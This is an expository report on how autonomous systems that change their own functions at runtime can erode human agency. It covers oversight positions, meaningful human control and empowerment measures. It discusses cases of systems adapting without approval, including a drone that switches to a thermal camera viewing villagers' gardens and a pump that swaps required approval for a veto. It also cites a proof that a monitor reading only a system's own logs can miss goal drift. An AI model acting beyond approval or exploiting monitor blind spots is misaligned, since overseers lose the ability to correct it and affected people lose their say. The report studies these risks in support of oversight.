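# Preserving human agency when autonomous systems change their own functions

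## Systems that change their own functions while they run

An autonomous system is a machine or program that acts with little or no human supervision, such as a delivery drone, a driverless car, or some kinds of software. Some of these systems also change what they do, or how they do it, while people are using them and without a person making the change. Engineers call this ability evolving functionality. It makes a system more useful in places that nobody could fully describe in advance, but the people who supervise the system or live beside it may end up with a different system from the one they accepted. Preserving human agency then means keeping people able to direct the system and to have a say in what it does to them.

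*Adaptable robots, ethics, and trust* (Sheir, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), an interview study of robot developers and users, applies the word "function" to what people intend a system to do, what it actually does and what it could do. The three can differ. A drone that an agency bought to count birds may also film gardens, and it could follow a person with the same camera. Any of the three may change during runtime, the period when a system is in use rather than being designed or tested.

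A system can be said to change its own functions if it would respond differently to the same situation after the change than before it. A drone that flies a different route next week because of what happened at a tree passes this same-situation test. Sheir and colleagues' example of evolving functionality is a drone that reacts to obstacles on its way to a destination. That seems too generous, because a drone can swerve round a tree with its program unchanged, which fails the test. Researchers do not apply any such test consistently, and some of their standard examples fail it.

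### One adaptation, step by step

The best-documented design of this kind is the self-adaptive system. *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (Mahdavi Hezavehi, 2025) describes it as having two parts: a managed system, which does the work, and a managing system, which monitors the managed system and its surroundings and makes changes to the managed system. In a network of battery-powered sensors, for instance, the managed system collects the readings, and the managing system adjusts the network to use as little energy as possible in collecting them. The managing system usually runs a cycle called the MAPE-K loop, in which it monitors, analyses, plans and executes using a shared store of knowledge. The loop dates back to IBM's work on self-managing computers in the early 2000s.

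*The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Autili, Memon and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a drone that monitors the natural environment. The drone changes its flight paths, sensors and data collection methods while it operates, and it has to balance accuracy against battery life, disturbance to wildlife, the privacy of people nearby and airspace rules. The paper describes the drone only in outline, so the place and figures that follow are fictional.

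Suppose the drone photographs a reed bed from a height of 50 metres. Its operator has set four goals. The drone must photograph at least 90 per cent of the reeds, startle no more than 5 per cent of the birds it passes, land with at least 20 per cent of its battery charge left and stay below the legal height limit of 120 metres.

In the first step, monitoring, the camera detects 80 birds, 12 of which take off as the drone passes. In the analysis step, the managing system compares this with the goals and finds that 15 per cent of the birds took off, three times the limit. It then estimates the effect of each available change, using a model in its knowledge store of how birds react to height and noise. It immediately rules out any option above 120 metres.

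| Option | Birds startled | Reeds covered | Battery at landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at 50 m | 15% | 98% | 27% |
| Climb to 80 m | 7% | 95% | 24% |
| Climb to 100 m, switch to thermal camera | 3% | 92% | 21% |
| Stay at 50 m, fly round the colony | 1% | 70% | 30% |

Only the climb to 100 metres with the thermal camera meets every goal. The planning step puts the actions in order, which are to move away from the nests, climb, switch cameras and redraw the rest of the route. Moving away comes first because climbing directly over the nests would startle more birds. In the execution step, the managing system sends these commands to the autopilot and the camera, and the survey continues. On the new path, 2 birds out of 70 take off. The managing system stores that result and corrects its model, and the next flight starts at 100 metres. The drone now flies differently with the same reeds and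 the same birds, so this adaptation passes the same-situation test.

No person approved the change. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* that the loop typically acts without human intervention, though designers can give people a place in it. The operator is in the loop if the drone cannot adopt a plan without the operator's contribution, and on the loop if the drone adopts plans by default but the operator can stop or override them.

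The new flight also threatens villagers' privacy. From 100 metres the camera takes in a wider area, including the gardens of a village beside the lake, and a thermal camera shows people after dark. None of the four goals covers privacy, so the loop scores the flight as a success. Autili and colleagues call such conflicts latent because they may emerge only when circumstances change. Decision methods also have a more general weakness. In Mahdavi Hezavehi's review, most methods rank options by expected benefit alone, some also consider the resources needed to make the change, and very few estimate the risk.

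### What changes, and how

The loop over the reed bed changed settings by choosing from options that designers had supplied. Some real designs are just as limited. Mahdavi Hezavehi describes a safety system for small drones in which an algorithm checks the aircraft's stability and situation and, if necessary, steadies it, makes it loiter or lands it on the spot. An engineer can test all three responses before any drone takes off.

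Learned behaviour is harder to test in this way. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022), a roadmap by British researchers on writing requirements for autonomous systems, describes drones that use machine learning to learn new manoeuvres for perching in uncertain wind. No designer wrote these manoeuvres, and the open problem is how to specify what the drones should do in conditions beyond their training.

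A system may also change the division of work between itself and a person. Abeywickrama and colleagues discuss powered mobility devices for children with disabilities, which must determine both when and how to help. Each time the device adjusts this, the child does more or less of the steering.

Finally, the goals themselves can change. Autili and colleagues borrow the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between hard and soft ethics. Hard ethics consists of the limits set by law and safety rules, which no adaptation may cross. Soft ethics covers the choices that remain within those limits. They argue that a drone should revise its targets within this remaining space while in use, since the acceptable disturbance to wildlife may depend on the season, the place and the feelings of local people. The 5 per cent limit over the reed bed would then change too. They offer a research agenda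 but no working mechanism, so nobody yet knows how well this would work. Changing the goals is still the most far-reaching of the four changes, because it alters the standard the loop uses to evaluate every later adaptation.

Researchers at the University of Bristol studied the different ways in which systems change their own functions while running. Their project ran from November 2020 to 2024, with £3 million from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder. It was one of six groups, or "nodes", in a programme on trustworthy autonomous systems, and its topic was functionality. According to the university's announcement, *Multidisciplinary Bristol team receives £3m to investigate trustworthiness of future robots*, the team chose drones, robot swarms and soft robots because they adapt in fundamentally different ways. Sheir and colleagues add that the three differ in predictability,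 in the uncertainty of their surroundings and in the consequences of failure.

Drones adapt mainly through learning, but telling whether a given drone is learning takes some care. In one experiment, the Bristol group (the TAS Functionality Node) trained flight controllers in simulation and then tested them on a fixed-wing aircraft in a wind tunnel. The researchers altered the aircraft, for example by increasing its inertia and extending its elevator, the surface that controls pitch. A controller trained on one highly accurate model of the aircraft could not handle these changes, while one trained on many randomly varied versions kept up its performance. The second controller did not need to relearn anything in the tunnel because its training had prepared it for a range of aircraft, so it fails the same-situation test even though it appeared to adapt.

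In a swarm, many simple robots follow rules about their neighbours and immediate surroundings, with no managing system or central plan. The group's behaviour emerges from their interactions, so a person could read every robot's rules without finding it there. The TAS Functionality Node worked with Toshiba on swarms that store and fetch items in places such as cloakrooms. One of the node's simulations showed that a small edit to each robot can make a large difference to the group. Robots that moved largely at random performed competitively at fetching boxes, and adding one simple rule that used a compass reading improved their performance drastically. Abeywickrama and colleagues point out that a swarm's functionality also shifts with the number of robots, so it can change when nobody has edited anything.

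Learning and emergence can also combine. Robohub's *Robots can now learn to swarm on the go* describes a Bristol robot swarm with enough onboard computing power to run artificial evolution, a process that tries out rules and selects among them. Until then, this process had usually run on an outside computer. The team kept the resulting rules human-readable so that engineers can check them.

Soft robots change through their bodies. The TAS Functionality Node built a suction cup, 30 millimetres across, that snaps from release to grip when the force of contact passes a threshold. It does this without complex sensing or control, and needs a pump only to reset. The cup handles irregular objects well, but after a reset the same push produces the same grip, so this is only loosely a change of function. Soft materials whose properties shift during use are a better example. The node also warns that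 a soft robot's exact configuration at any moment is difficult to know, which makes its performance hard to verify.

### Updates and drift

A manufacturer's update also changes a system after sale, but people write, test and release that change. *ARET*, the TAS Functionality Node's description of the interview study, states that people have generally permitted functions to change only slowly and under human control, whereas newer systems can change much faster and without a human controller.

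Continuous deployment, the practice of releasing new versions in a steady stream, is a borderline case between ordinary updates and self-change. Abeywickrama and colleagues see more and more systems that rely on data and are changed in this way. If an engineer reviews each version, these are ordinary updates released quickly. Suppose instead that a company's servers retrain a model every night on usage data and release it whenever it passes an automatic test. The company will probably still call this an update, but for anyone who wants to know who made the change, it is much closer to self-change because no person decided on that particular version.

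Performance drift is the reverse case, in which the system stays the same while the world around it changes. The child's mobility device shows that drift and self-change can be hard to separate. As the child's skills develop, help that suited them in spring may be too much by autumn. Abeywickrama and colleagues treat this as model drift, a growing mismatch between the system's model and the data it receives, which may be sudden, gradual or recurring. A device with a fixed model drifts in this way. It can avoid this by re-estimating the child's skill and withdrawing some help, but then it is changing itself to keep doing what people intended. Forbidding self-change would therefore not keep the device's help suited to the child.

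### Standards for finished products

In their roadmap, Abeywickrama and colleagues mainly criticize the rules for approving such systems. They write that most conventional methods of setting requirements are based on the assumption that engineers can specify them completely and precisely before the system goes into operation. Existing standards likewise proceed from requirements to design, implementation, testing and then deployment. For airborne systems, they list six standards and guidance documents, including DO-178C for aviation software and the British drone guidance CAP 722, and say that none covers the machine-learning systems then in development for drones. They say this gap is keeping swarms and drones with learned flight control out of use, and they call for certification that continues during operation.

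The paper is informed opinion that grew out of a workshop in September 2021. It describes the position in 2022 and names the standards without going through their clauses. The basic mismatch does seem real, however, because a test before release can only cover the behaviour the system has at that point. The node's later work starts from this problem. The TAS Functionality Node's closing statement presents as a key finding that evolving functionality raises significant considerations for specification, design, verification and regulation, which is close to where the project began. The node's methods are more specific. They include a procedure for assuring the safety of emergent behaviour, which the team worked through on the cloakroom swarm.

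### The dispute over "autonomous"

Three members of the Bristol node, Helen Smith, Kerstin Eder and Jonathan Ives, think the word "autonomous" is wrong for all of these systems. The TAS Functionality Node's *Hasta la vista baby* summarises their argument, which uses the T-800, the killer robot of the *Terminator* films, as an example. The T-800 adapts, makes decisions and has evolving functionality, but another agent sets its overall goals and limits, so it lacks the freedom of choice that autonomy implies. They worry that calling a system autonomous treats it as a moral agent that could answer for its bad decisions, when a computer cannot pay a fine or go to prison. They want language that places responsibility on the people who design, develop and operate the system.

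*Sources of Risk of AI Systems* argues that people retain far-reaching control over a machine learning system that learns its own rules, because they choose its learning algorithm, training data and task.

One reply is that engineers mean something narrower by "autonomy". An essay from HIIG, a Berlin institute for research on the internet and society, says that technical disciplines have settled on a fairly narrow sense of the word, which clashes with a philosophical tradition that mainly concerns human beings. Another reply is to split the concept. According to the University of Colorado Boulder's summary, *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, a 2013 article by Bradshaw, Hoffman, Johnson and Woods, gives as its first myth the idea that autonomy has a single dimension, and contrasts self-sufficiency with self-directedness. The reed-bed drone is fairly self-sufficient, since it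 flies without help, but its operator gave it its goals.

Smith, Eder and Ives are right about responsibility, but their argument works best where goals stay fixed. It needs adjusting for the drone that Autili and colleagues propose, whose limits would shift in use. Designers would specify how the drone acquires and revises preferences, and leave what Autili and colleagues call "empty slots" for the preferences themselves. People would still be responsible for that procedure, but they might not have chosen, or even foreseen, the goal it produced. The word "autonomous" is still in use despite the objection to it. Smith and Ives co-wrote a later study with Sheir and colleagues that uses "autonomous systems" throughout. The term does little harm in its engineering sense of acting with little or no supervision, so long as nobody takes it to imply moral agency.

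### Language models in the loop

Mahdavi Hezavehi cites a large 2023 survey as evidence that industry widely applies the principles behind the managed and managing system. The newer development is the use of generative AI inside the loop, especially large language models, which learn to interpret and produce language from vast amounts of text.

Li and colleagues list possible uses of language models at each stage of the loop. For monitoring, a language model can turn raw logs into structured data and pick out anomalies. For analysis and planning, it can reason over written documents such as software manuals, or several models in different roles can work out a decision together. It can also draw on failed attempts and store successful ones as skills for reuse. For execution, related models turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. A language model can also write or refine the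 knowledge store. Most of these uses are still only possibilities. Li and colleagues found few publications in the main conferences and journals on self-adaptive systems and had to gather material from neighbouring fields. Early trials include one that used language models as analysers and planners and another that adapted the configuration of faulty online services.

A planner built on a language model would not have to pick one of the four options in the drone's table. It could propose a fifth, such as waiting at the edge of the reeds and counting the birds by their calls, and then keep that as a skill for later flights. An engineer could no longer test every option before release, because no complete list would exist. Software agents that write their own tools also add to their own options in this way.

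Li and colleagues also expect language models to help the people on the loop by inferring what users prefer, explaining the system's decisions and showing the effects of a change so that a person can correct it. This would help the operator at the reed bed, who would otherwise learn of the new flight path after landing. But they caution that a language model's output simulates human reasoning, which does not show that the model reasons as older, rule-based AI does. A fluent explanation of a plan may therefore misdescribe how the system arrived at it.

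## What human agency is and why self-change may erode it

The drone at the reed bed met its operator's four goals by flying a route that the operator had neither chosen nor seen. Whether the operator lost anything depends on what human agency is. Here it means a person's capacity to form intentions and bring about what they intend, with the help of an autonomous system or in spite of it. The operator exercises agency by getting the survey they want. A villager who wants to sit in the garden without being filmed exercises it too, and may have to do so in spite of the drone.

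Control is narrower than agency, because it is power over the system itself. The villager has no control over the drone and probably wants none, but still has agency to lose. Oversight is a job, and Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define a human overseer as a person with the preparation and position to monitor a system consciously and intervene if necessary, to substantially reduce the risks AI causes. An overseer can do this on other people's behalf, so a system may have good oversight while most of the people it affects have no say in it.

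Personal autonomy requires more than agency. *Design for Human Autonomy* (2025), a Delft University of Technology white paper by van de Poel, Abou Eddahab-Burke and colleagues, contrasts human self-rule with the merely functional autonomy of a robot vacuum cleaner. People who rule themselves act on their own values and reasons, not on impulse or because someone has manipulated them. The white paper treats agency as one of three conceptions of autonomy, alongside freedom from interference and the responsibility to give reasons for one's choices. If a recommendation system has persuaded someone to want something, that person can still go and get it, so they have agency even though their autonomy is in doubt. Agency is easier to test than autonomy, but testing only for agency misses systems that work by changing what people want.

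### In the loop and on the loop

Engineers and lawyers often describe a person's position as in the loop or on the loop. Baum and Laux think these spatial terms hide a causal difference in whether the process can produce a decision without the person. They compare a person in the loop to a gate and a person on the loop to a switch. Someone on the loop can stop or override a single decision and can also alter the process itself.

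Requiring a person's approval can look very similar to giving them a veto. On an older scale of automation that Baum and Laux discuss, the computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion before carrying it out. The levels are only one step apart on the scale, but if the person falls asleep, the level 5 system stops while the level 6 system carries on.

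People on the loop also differ in when they can act. Some watch the system live and can stop a decision before it takes effect. Others read the logs each day or week and can correct only later behaviour. Baum and Laux add an anticipatory kind, in which a person sets limits in advance and can revise them after seeing how the system behaves. The reed-bed operator, who set four goals and can change them between flights, exercises this kind of oversight. Baum and Laux suggest that it may still work where a system acts too fast, too opaquely or on too large a scale for anyone to correct it while it runs, though they leave the details to later work.

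Research on self-adaptive systems uses the terms slightly differently. For Mahdavi Hezavehi, a person is in the loop if they help to carry out the functions of the managing system, and on the loop if they observe and act only when needed. The two definitions classify a person differently when the person helps but the system could do without them. Suppose the operator can enter how nervous the birds seem today, and the drone uses its stored model if the operator enters nothing. This operator would be in the loop under Mahdavi Hezavehi's definition, but on the loop under the causal one. The causal definition is more useful for questions about agency because it classifies people by what happens when they do nothing.

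The labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" apply only to particular decisions. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency before anyone can intervene. A self-adaptive system makes at least two kinds of decision, because the managed system decides how to act and the managing system decides how to change that behavior. A nurse might have to approve every dose that a pump suggests but have no say in how the pump relearns its suggestions. The pump might even learn that the nurse nearly always agrees and replace the approval with a chance to veto, which would move the nurse from in the loop to on the loop.

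A person can be in the loop without overseeing anything. Baum and Laux give the example of someone who clicks "approve" every time without exercising judgement.

### Meaningful human control after a change of function

The idea of meaningful human control came out of the debate on autonomous weapons, where many states and campaigners demanded it before anyone had a detailed theory of it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) developed such a theory from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. On their theory, people are responsible for an action if the mechanism that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven let the mechanism include machines, and arrive at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

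The tracking condition requires a system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. If those reasons or facts had been different, the system would have acted differently to match. One example of failure is an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It sorted new pictures correctly, which hid the fact that it relied on snow in the background and would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

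The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to meet two tests. This person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. They must also understand that other people may legitimately blame or otherwise react to them for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but feel no responsibility for its use, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. This case fails the tracing condition because no single person meets both tests.

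A system can still track moral reasons after its function changes, and sometimes tracking them requires a change. The moral reasons relevant at a reed bed differ between nesting season and winter, so a drone that could not adjust would stop tracking them. But the tracking condition concerns how a particular mechanism would respond, so testing the old mechanism provides little evidence about the new one. When the drone flew higher, it responded to the operator's reasons concerning birds but not to the villagers' reasons concerning privacy. Whether it meets the condition depends on whose reasons are relevant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately leave that open, requiring only that the reasons belong to human beings.

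Tracing is more fragile, because people understood the version they designed or tested, which may since have changed. Someone who knows how a system changes, and how far it can change, might still be "in a position to understand" it without knowing its current version. This is plausible for a drone that picks from four tested options, but much less so for perching manoeuvres that a drone has taught itself, or for a plan that a language model has just written. The second test may weaken as well, since an engineer can truthfully say that nobody wrote the behaviour. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also give users a duty to check that a system will let them do what they ought to do, as a pilot checks an aircraft before relying on it, but this check goes out of date when the system changes.

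Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, is more optimistic. He spreads control of an automated vehicle between people close to it, such as its driver, and more distant people, such as designers and regulators, and allows each of them to improve that control over time. Drivers get better with experience, and he writes that a vehicle that uses AI can be assumed to be learning to follow human reasons better too. That assumption needs more support than he gives it. A learning system improves on whatever signal its training provides, and that signal may not match human reasons, as with the wolf classifier.

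Even fully meeting both conditions would not protect everyone's agency. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war to gain an advantage. They conclude that both conditions hold, because the weapon does what the commander wants and the commander is plainly to blame. Meaningful human control ensures that someone is responsible for the system, but it does not give the people affected by the system, such as those under attack here, any influence over it.

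### The feeling of being in control

Psychologists use "sense of agency" to mean the experience of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. Evidence is mixed on whether this feeling falls whenever people lose control, so designers may not be able to rely on asking people whether they have lost it.

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, put 13 people from the French aerospace laboratory, none with particular flying expertise, in front of an aircraft simulator. When another aircraft appeared on the flight path, participants had to choose a new heading, enter it with a scroll wheel and press a button to engage it. In one version, they did all three steps. Each of the other versions gave the autopilot one more step, until participants only watched.

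After each trial, participants estimated the time between when the command was engaged and when a message reported the result. The true gap was 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds. People tend to perceive the gap between a voluntary action and its effect as shorter than an equal gap after an involuntary movement, so psychologists interpret longer estimates as a weaker sense of agency. After each block of nine trials, participants also rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre. With each increase in automation, the time estimates grew and the ratings fell. Within each person, longer estimates were strongly associated with lower ratings, with an average correlation of −0.84, though over only four levels of automation.

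The study is small, and automation made no significant difference at the shortest gap. The comparison with the last version is also less well controlled than the others, because that version had no button press and participants timed the gap from a light and a sound instead.

Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, found almost the reverse. In two experiments with 30 people each, participants used a joystick to keep a cursor at the centre of a moving bar. Without telling them, a computer reduced their errors by a percentage that varied from trial to trial. Participants felt more in control with 33 per cent assistance than with none. The feeling then levelled off and began to decline only when assistance exceeded 90 per cent. With full automation, when the joystick did nothing, participants felt less in control than they did with no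 assistance, although their ratings of their own performance kept rising.

The secrecy does not seem to fully explain the difference, since Ueda and colleagues cite earlier work in which assistance raised the sense of agency even when participants knew about it. A more likely explanation is that Ueda's participants kept steering throughout and saw good results, while Berberian's gave up whole steps of the task. The second experiment is more worrying for self-change because the joystick's effect changed repeatedly without notice, and over most of the range people felt at least as much in control while contributing less. Neither study followed a system that changed its own function over weeks of use, but a person who feels in control of an adapting system may only be noticing that things are going well.

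### Empowerment, a measure of influence

*What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a review of human interaction with machines, describes an experiment in which people had a stronger sense of agency when they had more alternatives to choose from. Empowerment measures the options themselves. It is the greatest amount of information that a person's actions could carry about what happens next. Formally, it is the maximum of I(A; S) over all the ways the person might choose actions, where A is the action, S is the later state, and I is their mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the state.

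Empowerment therefore measures potential influence, not what anyone does, as the introduction *Empowerment* (2013) stresses. In the original version, the later state is what the agent can sense, so influence counts only as far as the agent can observe it, as *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) makes explicit. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable courses of events that the person can produce, according to Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*.

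A powered wheelchair with four commands (forward, back, left and right) has four distinct outcomes, which give log₂ 4, or 2 bits, of empowerment. Suppose the chair's software learns that its user often scrapes the right side of door frames, and starts to treat "right" as "forward" near doors. Two commands now do the same thing there, so three outcomes remain and empowerment falls to log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits. This is the maximum, which the user reaches only by pressing the two duplicate commands less often than the others, so that each outcome occurs a third of the time. A user who pressed all four commands equally often would go forward half the time, and those presses would carry only 1.5 bits.

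If the software then swaps left and right without notice, there are still four outcomes, so empowerment stays at 2 bits, but a user who wants to go left goes right. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a general version of this for a related quantity, the information that a person's behaviour gives an observer about their goal. Someone can rewire an interface so that every goal leads to the wrong outcome without changing that information.

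A different measure, individual power, does change with the swap. For each goal a person might have, it takes the probability that they would reach the goal if they tried. It raises these probabilities to a chosen exponent, adds them up and takes the base-2 logarithm. The choice of exponent doesn't affect the result in the wheelchair example, where every probability is 0 or 1.

| State of the wheelchair | Distinct outcomes | Empowerment | Goals the user reaches | Individual power |
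|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original commands | 4 | 2 bits | 4 | 2 |
| "Right" does the same as "forward" | 3 | 1.58 bits | 3 | 1.58 |
| Left and right swapped without notice | 4 | 2 bits | 2 | 1 |
| Swapped, and the user has learned the swap | 4 | 2 bits | 4 | 2 |

In the last row, the chair has not changed back. The swap left the user with the same options but took away their knowledge of the commands, so they could regain control by learning the new ones. Learning would not help with the merged commands, because the user would still have no way to make the chair turn right near a door.

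Empowerment can also be high because a person can influence many things they do not care about. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that an assistant designed to maximise empowerment may prefer an interface that gives wide influence over such things to one that lets the person reach every goal. A wheelchair that could not turn, but could light up in a thousand colours, would score nearly 10 bits. They do not claim that any of their measures is a safe target for an AI system on its own. Empowerment is better used to detect when options have disappeared.

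*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) uses empowerment this way for bystanders. In its simulated grid worlds, an assistant moves boxes to increase one user's empowerment while a second simulated person pursues their own goals. The paper compares the second person's empowerment with what it would be under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. When the bystander loses out, actions that used to lead to different futures now lead to the same one, much like the merged commands. This happened in between 27 and 96 per cent of the generated worlds, depending on the set-up, and the rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective even when the layout stayed the same. The results show that an assistant can take away a bystander's influence without anyone intending it. However, the percentages can't be used to estimate how often this happens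 in homes or hospitals, because they come from grid worlds with simulated people who cannot change their behaviour in response.

### The argument in premises

The case against unsupervised self-change has three premises.

1. People have agency in relation to an autonomous system only so far as they know what it will do, have authority over what it may do and are able to intervene. People whom it affects but who do not direct it also need to have consented to what it does to them.
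2. A system that changes its own function without supervision can remove any of these conditions.
3. It can do so while performing better at its task.

It follows that self-change can erode human agency even when performance improves.

The four conditions are a working division made for this report, not an established theory. Much of the division comes from Baum and Laux, who write that people need capacities, information and authority as well as the right causal position. Consent comes from cases like Yang and colleagues' bystanders, who never agreed to the assistant. It counts here as part of agency, and not only as a moral requirement, because affected people usually have no controls, and giving or refusing consent is often the only way they can bring about what they intend with regard to the system. This holds even though a person filmed without permission can still act in other ways.

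The reed-bed drone illustrates the second and third premises. Its operator learned of the new route too late to stop it, nobody with authority had approved it, and the villagers had not agreed to a thermal camera. Yet the drone now served its operator's goals better.

A fuller log would not always restore the operator's knowledge. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *The Ineliminable Anchor*, prove a limit on any monitor that reads only a system's own record. If two runs could leave exactly the same record, and only one has drifted from its goal, the monitor must give both the same verdict and will be wrong about one. If a log shows few birds taking off, the birds may have been calm, or the thermal camera may have missed some that fled, so somebody has to look at the birds themselves. They also argue that people can automate routine checks, but that the authority to set or revise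 a system's goals must still be traceable to a person or institution.

The operator might reply that they bought an adaptive drone because they wanted it to adapt, so the new route carried out their intention. This is true for the kinds of change the operator foresaw, because delegating a choice is a way of exercising agency and the first premise does not require approval of every adjustment. But the operator had not considered the view into the gardens, and the villagers had delegated nothing, so the reply fails in both cases. The argument shows only that erosion can happen. How often each condition fails in practice is an empirical question.

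### Adaptation can enlarge agency

Self-change seems to enlarge agency rather than erode it in the powered mobility device that Abeywickrama and colleagues discuss, which adjusts its help as a child's skills develop. When a child cannot yet steer through a doorway, several different joystick commands all end at the door frame. With help, the same commands lead to different rooms. As the child improves, the device can withdraw some of its help so that small movements of the joystick matter again.

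Self-change is not bad for agency in general, but a particular device may still make the wrong change. A device that learned to avoid every collision might take a child through the nearest door whatever the child did with the joystick. It would have fewer accidents, but the child would have less influence over where they went. The child might not notice, since adults in Ueda and colleagues' study felt no loss of control under heavy assistance as long as they were doing well.

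What counts as an improvement is also open to question. Van Grunsven and Roeser, whom van de Poel and colleagues cite, criticise "ableist" designs that help disabled people to live as much as possible like non-disabled people, and so impose normality on people who may have found their own ways of doing things. A device that learned to make the child drive smoothly, as other children do, could override a jerky technique that suited the child well. Somebody who knows the child needs to be able to see such a change and reverse it. So although the mobility device is a strong case for self-change, it gives little support for leaving that change unsupervised.

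### Fixed systems also disempower people

People can lose agency even when a system does not change itself. A clerk who approves every output of a program that has not changed in ten years is not overseeing it. Yang and colleagues' assistants took influence from bystanders because of what they learned in training, and a copy that could no longer learn would keep blocking the same corridors. Berberian's participants felt less in control of an autopilot that stayed the same throughout each block of trials. Self-change may therefore be a distraction from the real problem, automation that gives people too little say.

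Much of this is also true, so freezing a system is not enough to protect anyone. But self-change makes the losses harder to repair. People can study a bad fixed system, complain about it and work round it, and what they learn about it stays true. The user of the wheelchair with swapped commands, for example, can learn the new layout in an afternoon and recover everything. If the software keeps rearranging the commands, the user never catches up, even though empowerment stays at 2 bits every day. Self-change can also make a safety test, an operator's training or a villager's agreement to a flight at 50 metres out of date, because each concerns the system as it was at the time.

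This advantage is a matter of degree, and other factors can outweigh it. A fixed system that shuts people out completely leaves them with less agency than one that changes a little, announces each change and lets people undo it.

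## Knowing what the system will do after it has changed

People direct a machine based on what they expect it to do. The operator at the reed bed starts the drone because they expect it to survey the reeds, and a wheelchair user pushes the joystick right because they expect the chair to turn right. If they are wrong, their action still has an effect, but probably not the one they wanted.

Expectations about what a system will do usually rest on what it has done so far, its specification, or both. Abeywickrama and colleagues use "specification" to mean a definitive description of a system for developing or validating it. They note that every technique for showing that a system is trustworthy, from mathematical proof to testing, needs a specification.

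When a system changes itself, its record and its specification both become less useful for predicting what it will do. The record describes a version that is no longer running. A detailed specification, such as "fly the survey at 50 metres", may be out of date. A looser one still applies, but people can predict less from it. The drone's four goals still held for the flight at 100 metres, and from them the operator could predict that the drone would cover most of the reeds and land with some charge left, but not the route or the thermal camera. Loose specifications are common in machine learning. According to Abeywickrama and colleagues, developers often specify an application by measures of optimisation and efficiency without tying them to what people need from it.

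The argument requires only that people can predict what they would act on. The manager of a cloakroom can direct a robot swarm without knowing where each robot will be, as long as they can predict whether coats will be returned. How much a change in the swarm harms the manager depends on whether it affects something they would act on and whether they find out in time.

### Naïve trust

Most people never read a specification. According to the TAS Functionality Node's *Ethics*, an outline of research led by Jonathan Ives, they watch a technology work reliably for a while and then assume that it will go on working as it has, even if they have no idea how it works. The node calls this naïve trust. It becomes less naïve as people learn how and why the technology works, and trust in the developer, manufacturer or retailer strengthens it.

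It is reasonable to judge a machine by its past behaviour if the machine stays the same. Ten years of safe journeys in a lift are good evidence that tomorrow's journey will be safe. The TAS Functionality Node gives two reasons why this approach fails when a system's function changes. Reliability becomes harder to assess over time, and it becomes difficult for anyone to predict the system's actions from its past ones. Even the manufacturer has this difficulty, so users also have less reason to trust the system because they trust its manufacturer. Users would then have to trust the process by which the system changes, which few of them can observe.

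In 2023, Ives and others in the team also surveyed the research literature on adaptive systems. They concluded that most of the ethical difficulty arises because people cannot explain what these systems do ("non-explicability" in the survey) and because the systems' behaviour fluctuates. The favoured solution in the literature is to build ethical requirements into the design from the start and back them with enforceable standards.

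A heating controller that relearns its timetable every month fluctuates, but its owner can read the new timetable on the screen. A neural network that nobody has altered since its release may be impossible to explain, but people can learn how it usually behaves and rely on that. Problems arise mainly when a system both changes and cannot be explained, because people can no longer rely on what it did before and do not understand it well enough to predict what it will do next.

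### What a clean record is worth after a change

A short calculation shows how much evidence a change can remove. Suppose that the drone has flown for 3,000 hours without a failure, and that failures, if they happen, come independently and at a constant rate of r per hour. The probability of no failures in T hours is then e^(−rT). To find the highest rate that the record leaves plausible, set this probability to 5 per cent:

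e^(−rT) = 0.05, so rT = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/T.

If a drone has flown 3,000 hours without a failure, engineers can say with 95 per cent confidence that its true failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000 hours, because a higher rate would produce a failure-free record that long less than 5 per cent of the time. But if the drone changed the way it flies 100 hours ago and only the hours since then count, they can say only that the rate is below about 3 in 100 hours.

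The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to stand under the drone. The chance of at least one failure in the next 100 hours is about 10 per cent at the old bound and 95 per cent at the new one. These are upper limits, and the drone may well have become safer, but the record since the change is too short to show it. Getting back to the old bound would take another 2,900 hours without a failure, and a drone that changes every 100 hours never flies that long between changes.

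Discarding all the older hours is often too strict, though. They still count in full for any part of the system that the change did not touch, such as the motors, and for situations in which the new version behaves exactly as the old one did. Suppose the drone has changed only how it flies over the bird colony, where it spends 5 per cent of its time. The old record still covers the other 95 per cent. Over the colony, the new version has flown for only 5 hours, which gives a bound of 3/5, or 0.6 failures per hour. Averaged over all flying time, that comes to 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03 failures per hour, the same 3 in 100 as before. The overall bound hardly improves, but the operator now knows where the uncertainty lies and can watch the drone closely for those few minutes of each flight.

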